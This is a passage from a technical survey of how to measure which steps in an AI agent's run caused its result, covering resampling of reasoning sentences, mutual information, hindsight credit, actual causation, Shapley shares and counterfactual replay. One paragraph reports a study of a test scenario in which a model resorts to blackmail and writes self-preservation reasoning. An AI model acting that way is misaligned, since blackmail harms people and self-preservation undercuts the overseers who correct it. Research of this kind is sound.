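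A mathematics problem can have many wrong answers, so the researchers compared whole distributions of answers instead of success rates. Let P be the distribution when the original sentence stays in place, and P′ the distribution when the model writes a sentence with a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σₓ P′(x) ln(P′(x) / P(x)),

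where x runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. To decide whether a new sentence had a different meaning, the researchers used a program that scores the similarity of sentences.

Restricting the comparison to redraws with a different meaning changes the result a lot. Suppose the research agent picked the right source, and the only outcome measured is whether its answer is right. Its success rate is 0.8 with that choice and 0.74 with an unrestricted redraw, a divergence of 0.01. If only redraws that picked something else count, the second rate falls to 0.2 and the divergence rises to 0.83. The restricted comparison measures the effect of choosing differently, however rarely the agent would do so. But only about ten of 100 redraws would pick the other source, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable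 when fewer than ten redraws differ.

Sentences in which the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and reconsidered, had the most influence. Calculations were the most common type of sentence but had less influence. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. It can miss the importance of an early sentence that starts a useful line of thought, because the model has to answer before it can follow that thought.

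One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading digit needs only three. Its expected accuracy fell over several sentences, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Interrupting the model there and forcing it to answer did not reveal the improvement.

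After a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a test scenario where a model can resort to blackmail, using only the runs in which the removed content never returned. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, then had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. With the original measure, all types of sentence had looked about equally important. However, runs in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways too, so some of the measured effect may not come from the missing idea.

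Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail usually had an effect close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. This supports drawing alternatives from the agent's own policy. Even then, changing a single step may have little effect on the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that the model can often recover the right answer from other steps.

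Du and colleagues object to using the divergence at all, because it doesn't show whether a sentence made the final answer more or less likely, and it can be large because probability moved between answers that nobody cares about. They instead use the advantage, measured as the change in the probability of the model's final answer. The average squared advantage under the policy equals the variance of the Q-values, but a single action's advantage can be small even in an important state. For example, picking the right source raises the research agent's probability of success by only 0.06, while picking the wrong one lowers it by 0.54.

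Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from every step in thousands of answers to mathematics problems. When the probability is near 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 50 runs each has a standard error of 0.1, so a step with no effect would seem to change the probability by more than 0.1 about a third of the time. To reduce this error, they assumed that the probability stays constant over stretches of text and changes only at a few points, which let them combine the runs from neighboring steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

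Only 1.8% of steps met this standard in the main set of answers from their smallest model. In one geometry problem, a sentence in which the model decided to recheck its setup had no effect, but a very similar later sentence led it to a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Some chains of reasoning contained no consequential step, often because the model was already likely to reach its answer before it wrote anything.

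Resampling takes a lot of computation, so some methods try to avoid it. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) keeps the original text and looks for eight points where the model was uncertain about what to write next. At each point, it stops the model from directly using one earlier chunk of its reasoning and measures how the model's predictions for the next piece of text change. This took about 12 seconds per problem for a small model. Across four models, the most influential 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total influence.

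That is less concentrated than Du and colleagues' result might suggest, but the two figures aren't comparable because Chang measures influence on the model's next predictions, which need not affect the final answer. Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling to future work. The method also starts from points of uncertainty, so it can miss a mistake that the model made with confidence.

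## How strongly the action is tied to the result

Resampling takes many new runs. An evaluator who already has records of finished runs can instead check how strongly actions are associated with outcomes. If the research agent usually succeeds after picking one source and usually fails after picking the other, then knowing either the source or the result helps to guess the other.

### Mutual information

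*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to measure how much an agent's actions reveal about its returns. For a single state s, the formula is

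I(A; R | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) D(p(R | s, a) ‖ p(R | s)).

Here p(R | s, a) is the distribution of outcomes after action a, p(R | s) is the distribution before the agent chooses, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with logarithms to base 2. Arumugam and colleagues then average over the states the agent visits.

Picking the right source raises the research agent's probability of success from 0.74 to 0.8, a divergence of 0.014 bits, and picking the wrong one lowers it to 0.2, a divergence of 0.920 bits. The mutual information is therefore

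0.9 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 0.920 = 0.105 bits.

The figure is 0 bits for wording the note and 0.047 bits for deciding whether to check. A deletion rate of one attempt in 1,000 would raise the second figure only to 0.049 bits.

Because mutual information compares whole distributions, it can detect a difference that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between a guaranteed payment of 1 and a fair bet that pays 0 or 2. Both Q-values are 1, so the Q-value spread and the variance of the Q-values are 0. But the agent's choice can always be inferred from the payment, so the mutual information is 1 bit. This is useful to someone who cares about risk. However, mutual information does not reflect the size of the stakes, and would still be 1 bit if every payment were a million times larger.

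Arumugam and colleagues argue that some tasks are hard to learn because of *information sparsity*, rather than the sparse rewards that researchers often blame. Adding the same constant to every reward makes rewards plentiful without making the task any easier. They call a task information-sparse if the mutual information, averaged over states, is at most some small number ε for every policy the agent might start with. In a large maze with a reward only at the goal, a beginner who moves at random almost always scores 0, so its moves carry almost no information about its score. Mutual information near zero can therefore mean that the agent is too weak to succeed, even if some of its decisions would matter a great deal for a better agent.

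### How likely the action looks in hindsight

Mutual information describes a decision as a whole. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives credit to a particular action by comparing its probability before and after the outcome is known. Let h(a | s, R) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the run ended with outcome R. The *hindsight ratio* is h(a | s, R) / π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of the action before the outcome is known. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability of the outcome after that action divided by its probability before the choice. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to the chance of that outcome.

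| Action | Probability beforehand | After a success | Ratio | After a failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right source | 0.9 | 0.973 | 1.08 | 0.692 | 0.77 |
| Wrong source | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.27 | 0.308 | 3.08 |

Arumugam and colleagues show that the average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information. The average over the four combinations in the table is again 0.105 bits.

The ratio also gives the advantage of an action:

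A(s, a) = E[(h(a | s, R) / π(a | s) − 1) × R],

where the average covers all runs from s, including those in which the agent did something else. Failures contribute nothing because they score 0, and successes occur with probability 0.74. The advantage of the right source is 0.74 × (1.081 − 1) = 0.06, and that of the wrong source is 0.74 × (0.270 − 1) = −0.54, the same figures as before. The attraction is that every run provides evidence about every action, so an agent can learn about an action it rarely takes.

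Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that uses only the runs in which the agent took the action:

A(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, R)) × R | a].

The formula works only if the action could have led to every outcome possible from that state. For example, deleting the work is the most harmful action available and can't lead to success, so every run with a deletion scores 0 and the formula gives deletion an advantage of 0. Its true advantage is about −0.8.

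In another version, h depends on a later state instead of the final score. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small tasks, averaging over 100 training runs. In one task, the first decision determined the reward at the end, but the agent also received random rewards along the way. Conditioning on the later state worked best despite this noise, while conditioning on the final score did about as well as a standard method. In another task, where the agent couldn't see which state it had reached, only conditioning on the final score helped.

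A later state can also contain too much detail. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method reduces to REINFORCE, a basic training method that credits every action with all the reward that follows. Language-model agents have this problem because the transcript records everything they did. If the research agent had a 1% chance of choosing a particular wording for its note, that probability becomes 100% given the finished transcript, which contains the wording. The ratio is therefore 100, even though the wording had no effect on success.

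Too little detail is also a problem. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a 100-step task with two branches. The reward depends on the last action in one branch and on a coin flip near the start in the other. Both branches end with the same observation, and hindsight credit does not distinguish them.

Even with the right outcome to condition on, h still has to be estimated. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a straightforward version with neural networks made almost no progress on Atari games. The network that estimated h learned too slowly, and its errors could make the agent repeat a single action when rewards were negative. They changed the network to start from the agent's policy and learn only a correction to it, and replaced raw rewards with the difference from the expected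 reward. This version beat a standard method on many games where it is hard to tell which actions earned the reward.

### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly in a game with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes. Instead, they compare the result with what Alice could have expected if she had known how good Megan was. The credit for her action is

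R − V(s, Φ),

where Φ stands for facts revealed later in the run that help to predict the outcome but contain no information about the action. Megan's ability qualifies because nothing Alice did caused it. Under this condition, training on the estimate remains correct on average, and its variance is no higher than that of the usual R − V(s).

A neural network learns Φ from the whole run. A second network is trained to predict the action from Φ, and the first network is penalized when Φ makes that prediction easier. If Φ contains information about the action, then Φ already explains the result and the action gets no credit. In the extreme case, the method attributes every result to luck and the agent learns nothing.

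In the main experiment, an agent could pick up a key, collect apples, and then use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. The apples' value was set at random for each game, at either 1 or 10 each, and this variation hid the benefit of the key. Mesnard and colleagues' agents learned quickly and consistently to open the door. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening it, and both versions of hindsight credit also did worse than the new method.

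Meulemans and colleagues keep the hindsight ratio but condition on the reward, or on the object that produced it, instead of the full state. Their *contribution coefficient* is

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1,

where u is the rewarding outcome. For a success, it is 0.08 for the right source and −0.73 for the wrong one. The wording of the note gets 0, because a success tells us nothing about which wording the agent chose. In a version of the key task, the researchers increased the distance between the key and the door. Their method continued to work well while hindsight credit and the other methods got worse. They also prove, for a simplified task with one decision and one reward, that conditioning on less detail never increases the variance, provided that u still determines the expected reward.

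Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the outcome of a run into parts. They treat chance events as the moves of an imaginary second player, called nature, whose moves have advantages of their own. Without discounting, the result is

R = V(s₀) + Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The first term is the average outcome from the start. The A terms are the agent's advantages, or skill. The B terms are luck. Each is the value of the next state minus the value expected given the agent's action.

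In the run where the research agent picks the right source, skips the check and gets the answer wrong, the chance of success starts at 0.74, rises by 0.06 with the choice of source and falls by 0.1 when the agent skips the check. That leaves 0.7, the success rate without a check, and the remaining −0.7 is due to bad luck. If the answer had been right, luck would have contributed +0.3, and the agent's two choices would have received the same credit as before. This method avoids crediting or blaming the agent for luck, but it can't show whether a check would have prevented this particular failure, because that requires a counterfactual about a single run.

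"Skill" here means only how much better an action does than the agent's own average. An agent that always makes the best choice therefore has advantages of 0 throughout, and all of its ability appears in the first term.

Pan and Schölkopf tested the idea on five simplified Atari games, using data from earlier versions of each agent's policy. Correcting for the agent's actions improved the scores considerably in games without chance events, where correcting for luck added nothing, while both corrections helped in games with chance events. But estimating luck required a learned model of how the environment responds to each action, which is much harder to build for the web than for a small video game.

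### When the tie is misleading

Mutual information is never negative, so it can't show whether the agent is choosing well. An agent that picked the wrong source nine times out of ten would succeed in 26% of runs, but its choice of source would still share 0.105 bits of information with the result. The hindsight ratio and the advantage distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Like resampling, all these measures lose information about an action the agent almost never takes. If the research agent picked the wrong source once in 100 runs instead of once in ten, the mutual information would fall from 0.105 to 0.012 bits. If it always picked the right source, the mutual information would be 0 and the hindsight ratio would be 1 after every outcome.

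A more serious problem is that actions and outcomes can be correlated without one causing the other. Suppose that checking an answer had no effect, but the agent checked 90% of hard questions and only 10% of easy ones. If half the questions were hard, and the agent got 60% of the hard ones and all of the easy ones right, it would succeed in 64% of runs with a check and 96% without. An evaluator who ignored difficulty would calculate 0.13 bits for a useless check, more than for the choice of source, and would conclude that checking lowers the success rate.

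An evaluator can isolate an action's effect by comparing only runs that were in the same state, including everything that influences both the action and the outcome. This is possible in principle for a language model, because its next action depends only on the preceding text and random sampling. Among runs with identical text up to that point, only chance determines which action the model takes, so a systematic difference in outcomes must be an effect of the action. But two long runs rarely have identical text, so the evaluator has to group similar situations, and hidden differences between them can again influence both the action and the outcome. Replay avoids this by restoring the same state every time.

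### Hindsight scores for language-model agents

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapted the hindsight ratio to train language models. They avoid training a separate network to estimate h by using the agent's own model:

1. Add the successful outcome to the prompt for a step, and read off the probability that the model gives to each token (a short piece of text) of the recorded action.
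2. Average the logarithms of these probabilities, divide by 5, and take the exponential. This is the action's score.
3. Divide by the average score of all actions in the run, and limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. Multiply by the discounted return of the run.

Tan and colleagues standardize the scores across a group of runs and add them to the usual training signal, which on its own gives every step in a run the same credit. Scoring took only 8.3% of the training time because the model doesn't have to generate any new text. Dividing the log probability by 5 compresses the differences, so typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 become scores of 0.98 and 0.79.

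The original ratio divides by the probability of the same action before the outcome was known. Tan and colleagues consider this intractable for free text, so their third step divides by the average over the run's actions instead. An action can therefore score well just because the agent was always likely to take it. Suppose the research agent picks the right source, checks its answer and succeeds. The true ratios are 1.08 for the source and 1.13 for the check, in the same order as their advantages of 0.06 and 0.1. If each action were one token and the model's hindsight probabilities were exactly right, Tan and colleagues' formula, applied to these two decisions, would reverse the order, giving 1.05 for the source and 0.95 for the check.

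The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model nonetheless rose with training from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online store. A rival method that compares actions taken from the same state reached 90.8% and 72.8%. With a smaller model, giving the hindsight scores more weight steadily improved the success rate on ALFWorld, from 72.8% without them to 87.0% at full weight.

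Better training doesn't show that the scores identify the important steps. Tan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave low scores to early steps such as walking to a place or opening a container, even though success depended on them. Averaging each step's score with the next one's raised the success rate on ALFWorld to 96.9%. As Zhang points out in the survey, knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from causal contribution. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) ran a replay test and found no clear correlation between an adapted version of these scores and the measured effects of the steps.

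## Responsibility for what happened in one actual run

The measures so far describe what tends to happen when an agent makes a decision. After a failure, people usually want to know whether a particular decision caused the result in that run. For example, when the research agent picked the right source but got the answer wrong, they might ask whether the missing check caused the failure.

Courts also have to decide whether a particular act caused a particular outcome. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the plaintiff in a medical malpractice case must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach in the standard of care. This "but-for" test is the natural starting point for judging whether a decision was responsible for the outcome of a single run.

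### Pivotal votes and degrees of responsibility

The but-for test fails when a result has more causes than it needs. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes passes the test, because changing it would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote passes, so the victory seems to have no cause.

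Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a looser test, which they call *actual causation*. Roughly, an action caused an outcome if both happened and the outcome would have depended on the action under some change to the other facts. The outcome must still occur under that change if the action stays the same. In the 11–0 election, switching five votes makes the result 6–5. The candidate still wins, but would lose if any one of the six remaining supporters also switched. Any of the eleven votes could be among those six, so all eleven are causes.

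Chockler and Halpern turn the number of changes into a *degree of responsibility*:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that makes the action pivotal. An action that isn't a cause gets 0. Each supporter's responsibility is 1 in the 6–5 election, where k = 0, and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where k = 5. If the vote were 1001–0, it would be 1/501.

The formula counts changes but ignores how likely they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition of causality that accounts for what is normal or typical. The formula also ignores what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern handle this with a separate *degree of blame*, which is the average responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one, that marksman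 has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, an agent that acts on a false search result could be fully responsible for a failure but hardly to blame for it.

The result also depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy never misses, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Chockler and Halpern assign Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, but only in a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle. In a model with just the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes. An engineer whose logs contain only actions and final scores could likewise blame a step that had no effect.

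### Backup steps

Sequential tasks often include a step that runs only if an earlier one doesn't. Suppose the research agent checks its answer and corrects a mistake, but would have run a second check if it had skipped the first. The second check would also have caught the mistake, so the first fails the but-for test, and replaying the run without it would show no effect. The first check is still an actual cause of the success, because the answer would have been wrong if neither check had run.

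The agent's degree of responsibility depends on whether keeping the second check switched off counts toward k. Chockler and Halpern's original formula counts only changes to the recorded run. The second check didn't run, so keeping it off is not a change, k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the formula to teams of agents and counts every action that has to stay fixed, so k is 1 and the responsibility is 1/2.

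Triantafyllou and colleagues criticize this result with the example of an assassin who poisons someone's water, and would have done so later if the water were not already poisoned. The backup plan reduces the assassin's responsibility from 1 to 1/2, so a more determined killer looks less responsible. They propose not counting an agent's own backup actions, which restores the value to 1. That seems right for assigning blame. An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure may prefer 1/2, since it shows that fixing one step wouldn't have been enough.

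Holding later actions fixed can also produce strange causes when several agents react to one another. In another example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. If the assassin's action is held fixed, moving the antidote to the wine would save the victim. The bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of the death under Halpern and Pearl's definition, even though the assassin would have switched to the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition excludes it because an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run as in the actual one. Their definition also requires that the cause and the fixed actions together include nothing unnecessary.

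They tested the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. In games with 12 actions in total, most runs had at least 13 actual causes, since a cause can be a combination of actions. A list that long doesn't help an engineer much. Correcting for the problems above changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. Finding the causes also takes a lot of computation, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to look for them.

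### Dividing responsibility into shares

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to anything meaningful. In the 6–5 election, six people each have a responsibility of 1. The *Shapley value*, which comes from economics, instead divides a joint result into shares. Add the contributors to a group one at a time and record how much each addition changes what the group can achieve. A contributor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

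φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(Bᵢ with i) − v(Bᵢ)],

where Bᵢ is the group of contributors who come before i and v is what a group can achieve. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) includes a proof that this is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions.

In the election, let v be 1 if a group of the winning side's supporters could reverse the result by changing their votes, and 0 otherwise. If the vote is 6–5, the first supporter in any order is decisive, so each of the six gets 1/6 of the responsibility. If the vote is 11–0, the sixth supporter is decisive, so each of the eleven gets 1/11.

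*Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) applies the Shapley value to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement. The method gives an adversary control of one or more parts of the system and tests whether the system can still meet the requirement. Suppose an adversary could make the research agent fail by controlling its choice of source, or by controlling both of two checks. The adversary could take control of these three steps in six possible orders. The choice of source is decisive in four of them and each check in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A method that altered one step at a time would miss both checks, because controlling either alone has no effect.

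*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes extending this approach to rate individual states, and *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) extends it to systems of interacting components that must never reach a bad state.

Handing control to an adversary measures what could go wrong, so it resembles the Q-value spread more than a judgment about one run. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) separates this forward-looking kind of responsibility from two backward-looking kinds, which start from one actual play of a game. It uses Shapley values for all three, and cautions that the values only compare players within a single game. This seriously limits their use for deciding whether a run had any important decisions, because the shares add up to the same total whether one step was decisive or a hundred steps contributed equally. A step's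 share can also fall just because more steps contributed.

The exact calculation also becomes impossible for long runs. The steps in a 20-step run can form about a million different groups, and those in a 100-step run can form about 10³⁰, so estimates for language-model agents have to rely on sampling.

### Rerunning the task with the same luck

Judging what caused a result requires knowing what would have happened in the same run after a different action. A *structural causal model* makes this possible by separating chance from everything else:

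sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ).

Here f is a fixed rule and the noise uₜ contains all the luck at step t. The agent's choice of action can have its own noise too. Once the noise is known, the whole run is determined, so an evaluator can work out an alternative in three steps:

1. Recover the noise, by working out which values could have produced the recorded run and how likely each of them is.
2. Change the action.
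3. Run the task forward again with the recovered noise.

The third step is what separates this from ordinary replay, which draws new luck for everything after the changed action.

For the research agent, suppose that u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that the answer is right whenever u is below the success rate. The success rate without a check is 0.7, so the failed run had a u between 0.7 and 1. With a check, the rate is 0.9, so the answer would have been right for any u below 0.9. The probability that a check would have prevented this failure is therefore

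(0.9 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 2/3.

Ordinary replay would give 0.9, because it ignores the evidence that something was already going wrong in this run.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses recovered noise to look for a better version of a recorded run that differs in at most k actions. The method works backward from the last step. In each state, it compares the recorded action with the best alternative, which uses up one of the remaining changes. This avoids trying every combination of changes. The paper tests the method on synthetic data and on records of cognitive behavioral therapy. If changing one action turns a failure into a success, at least one decision was pivotal in the but-for sense.

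### Why success rates don't settle the answer

The 2/3 figure depends on the rule f, and different rules can produce the same success rates. Suppose there are 100 equally likely settings of the noise. The right source leads to success in 80 of them and the wrong source in 20. The agent picks the right source and succeeds, so the noise had one of those 80 settings. The chance that the wrong source would have failed depends on how much the two groups of successful settings overlap.

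| Successes with the wrong source | Settings where both sources succeed | Probability that the wrong source would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| All occur where the right source also succeeds | 20 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Unrelated to those with the right source | 16 | 64/80 = 0.80 |
| All occur where the right source fails | 0 | 80/80 = 1 |

The probability can be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. More data won't narrow this range, because the agent picks only one source in each run, and nobody sees what would have happened with the other source and the same luck.

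Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula that covers every possible rule. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome after the recorded action, and q the probability of the opposite outcome after the alternative. With two outcomes, the probability that the alternative would have changed the result lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

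In the failed run without a check, p is 0.3 and q is 0.9, which gives a range from 2/3 to 1. So the missing check probably caused the failure, whatever the rule.

The range can also be too wide to be useful. Every wording of the research agent's note leads to success 80% of the time, so the decision scores 0 on all the measures based on averages. But if the run fails, p is 0.2 and q is 0.8, and the probability that another wording would have succeeded can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two wordings always fail together and 1 if each fails only when the other succeeds, so a decision that makes no difference on average can still have determined the result of a particular run.

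### The Gumbel-max assumption

Most researchers have avoided the problem by assuming a particular rule. Oberst and Sontag propose that a good rule should have *counterfactual stability*. This means that a different action can replace the observed outcome with another one only if it raises the other outcome's probability relative to that of the observed one. If outcome i occurred, and the new action changes the probabilities from p to p′, the outcome can change to j only if

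p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

When the only outcomes are success and failure, this assumption means that switching to an action with a higher success rate never turns a success into a failure. The wrong source would then have failed with probability 0.75, and a check would have prevented the failure with probability 2/3. Both values are the lowest in their ranges because, with two outcomes, the assumption always selects the smallest possible effect, so it can understate how responsible a decision was but can't overstate it.

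Stability may not determine a single answer when there are more than two outcomes, so Oberst and Sontag add the *Gumbel-max* rule. Each possible next state gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The state with the highest score occurs. To find out what would have happened after another action, an evaluator keeps random numbers consistent with the recorded result and changes only the probabilities to those for the other action. The rule is popular because it satisfies stability and works with any list of probabilities.

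Oberst and Sontag tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A near-optimal treatment policy, standing in for a physician, generated the records. The researchers then trained a new policy on these records with the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the original, although it was much worse. The average over counterfactual runs was similarly inflated.

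The individual runs were more informative. In 10% of the records, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick recovery because it did not include glucose. The counterfactual was wrong, but it led the researchers to the flaw. This supports using such runs to choose cases for expert review, but not accepting them as findings about what would have happened.

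Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max rule from other rules with the same probabilities. Lally and colleagues object that the rule can also give unreasonable answers. In their example, a process moves from state 0 to state 1, although it was equally likely to move to state 2 or stay where it was. They then consider a different starting point, from which the process has a 40% chance of reaching state 0 and a 60% chance of reaching state 2. The recorded move gives no reason to favor either state, so the probabilities should arguably stay the same, but the Gumbel-max rule shifts them to 35% and 65%.

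### Bounds instead of a single answer

Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest probability of each transition across all the rules that fit the task. They prove that exact formulas exist for these bounds, whereas earlier methods had to solve optimization problems that grew exponentially with the size of the task. Calculating the bounds was 4 to 251 times as fast as building the corresponding Gumbel-max model.

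Bounds with no assumptions can be very wide, so the paper's main method adds two. The first is stability, which it applies to every alternative state and action, but only given the recorded transition. Because it doesn't require stability for transitions that might have occurred instead, a range can remain even with two outcomes. The second, *counterfactual monotonicity*, means that observing an outcome can't lower its probability in the imagined run, or raise the probability of one that was possible but didn't occur. For the research agent, these assumptions narrow the range from 0.75–1 to 0.75–0.80 for the wrong source, and from 0.67–1 to 0.67–0.90 for the missing check. Monotonicity seems reasonable here, since a success suggests that the question was easy. It would be wrong for a question that only the usually worse source could answer.

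The bounds are more useful when the task is less random. Their average width was 0.08 in a maze with fairly predictable moves and 0.55 in a much more random version. Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to choose better actions for 100 recorded runs in each of five tasks. In every task, their choices scored higher than those based on Gumbel-max in the worst case across all possible rules. In a sepsis simulation, for example, their choices averaged 1,660 and the Gumbel-max choices averaged −85. This comparison favors their method, which is designed to maximize the worst case. When they averaged over possible rules instead, the Gumbel-max choices did better on one sepsis run that had ended badly.

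The transition probabilities usually come from limited data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also account for this in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They estimated how well a better policy would have done in the maze, where its true average score is 333. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with data from 10,000 runs, and 241 and 389 with data from a million. With perfect knowledge of the probabilities, they would still have been 249 and 387, so nearly all of the uncertainty remaining after a million runs came from not knowing the rule.

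The same paper gives a way to find the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen average score under every possible rule. Lally and colleagues describe these changes as a counterpart of actual causes when neither the noise nor the rule is known. In one maze run that ended in a fire, changing one action let most alternative runs avoid the fire, but none reached the goal. Changing two actions let over 60% reach it. The number of decisions responsible for a failure therefore depends on which better result the failure is compared with. The Gumbel-max rule often underestimated how many changes were needed.

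### Recovering the noise of a language model

These bounds require a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for an agent that works on the open web. But software draws the random numbers that determine a language model's text, so a developer can save them instead of inferring them afterward.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a simulated mobile network and reports on the results. It estimates what the report from a given run would have contained if the user had given a different instruction. The researchers reused the random numbers the agent's model had drawn, and trained a neural network to infer the mobile network's noise from the recorded results. They could check their estimates against the true report by rerunning the simulation with the same random seed. In 100 test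 cases, a language model judged their report closest to the true one 92 times, and a report from a fresh run closest 8 times. The method can also produce a set of reports that contains an adequate match with a chosen probability. But the agent acted in a single round, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work over dozens of steps.

Saving the random numbers doesn't fully solve the problem of the unknown rule. Two programs can pick words with identical probabilities but use their random numbers differently, which would lead to different answers about what the model would have written. The answer is correct for the program that actually ran, but it depends on an implementation detail that has no effect on how often the agent succeeds.

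In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) work with the meaning of an action instead of its exact words. The possible meanings come from another language model or from a set of categories supplied by experts. On two writing tasks and a text-based game about social decisions, the method's alternative actions were more consistent in meaning with the originals, and with one another, than those from a word-by-word method. This consistency is desirable but doesn't establish that the agent would have taken those actions.

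## Separating a step's own effect from the steps that follow it

Replaying a run from a particular step also redraws every random step after it, so a change in the score may not be due to that step. Suppose the research agent picks the right source, writes its note and gets the answer right, so the run scores 1. An engineer then has the agent write the note again and finish the run, many times. The wording of the note makes no difference, but only 80% of the new runs succeed, because the agent sometimes skips the check and sometimes has bad luck. The expected score therefore falls from 1 to 0.8.

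A failed run can be even more misleading. If the agent picked the right source but got the answer wrong, redrawing the source raises the expected score from 0 to 0.74, while redrawing the note raises it to 0.8. The irrelevant note therefore seems to matter more than the choice of source. More replays would not fix this, because they only reduce the noise in the two estimates.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a training method that subtracts the score of one replay with a different action from the score of the recorded run. For the note, the difference would be +1 in 16% of cases, −1 in another 16%, and 0 in the rest. The nonzero differences are due entirely to chance, but they cancel over many runs, which may be good enough for training.

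*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun et al., 2026) instead compares two replays from the same restored state. One repeats the recorded action, the other takes an alternative, and the agent then finishes both runs. For the note, both replays have an expected score of 0.8, so the average difference is 0. This fixes the problem for averages, but it ignores how the recorded run ended, so it can't show what caused that particular result.

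### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, compares replays with the recorded run but adds a rule for interpreting them. It keeps every step before the one under study as it was, changes something at that step, and runs the agent forward several times. An engineer can make five kinds of change:

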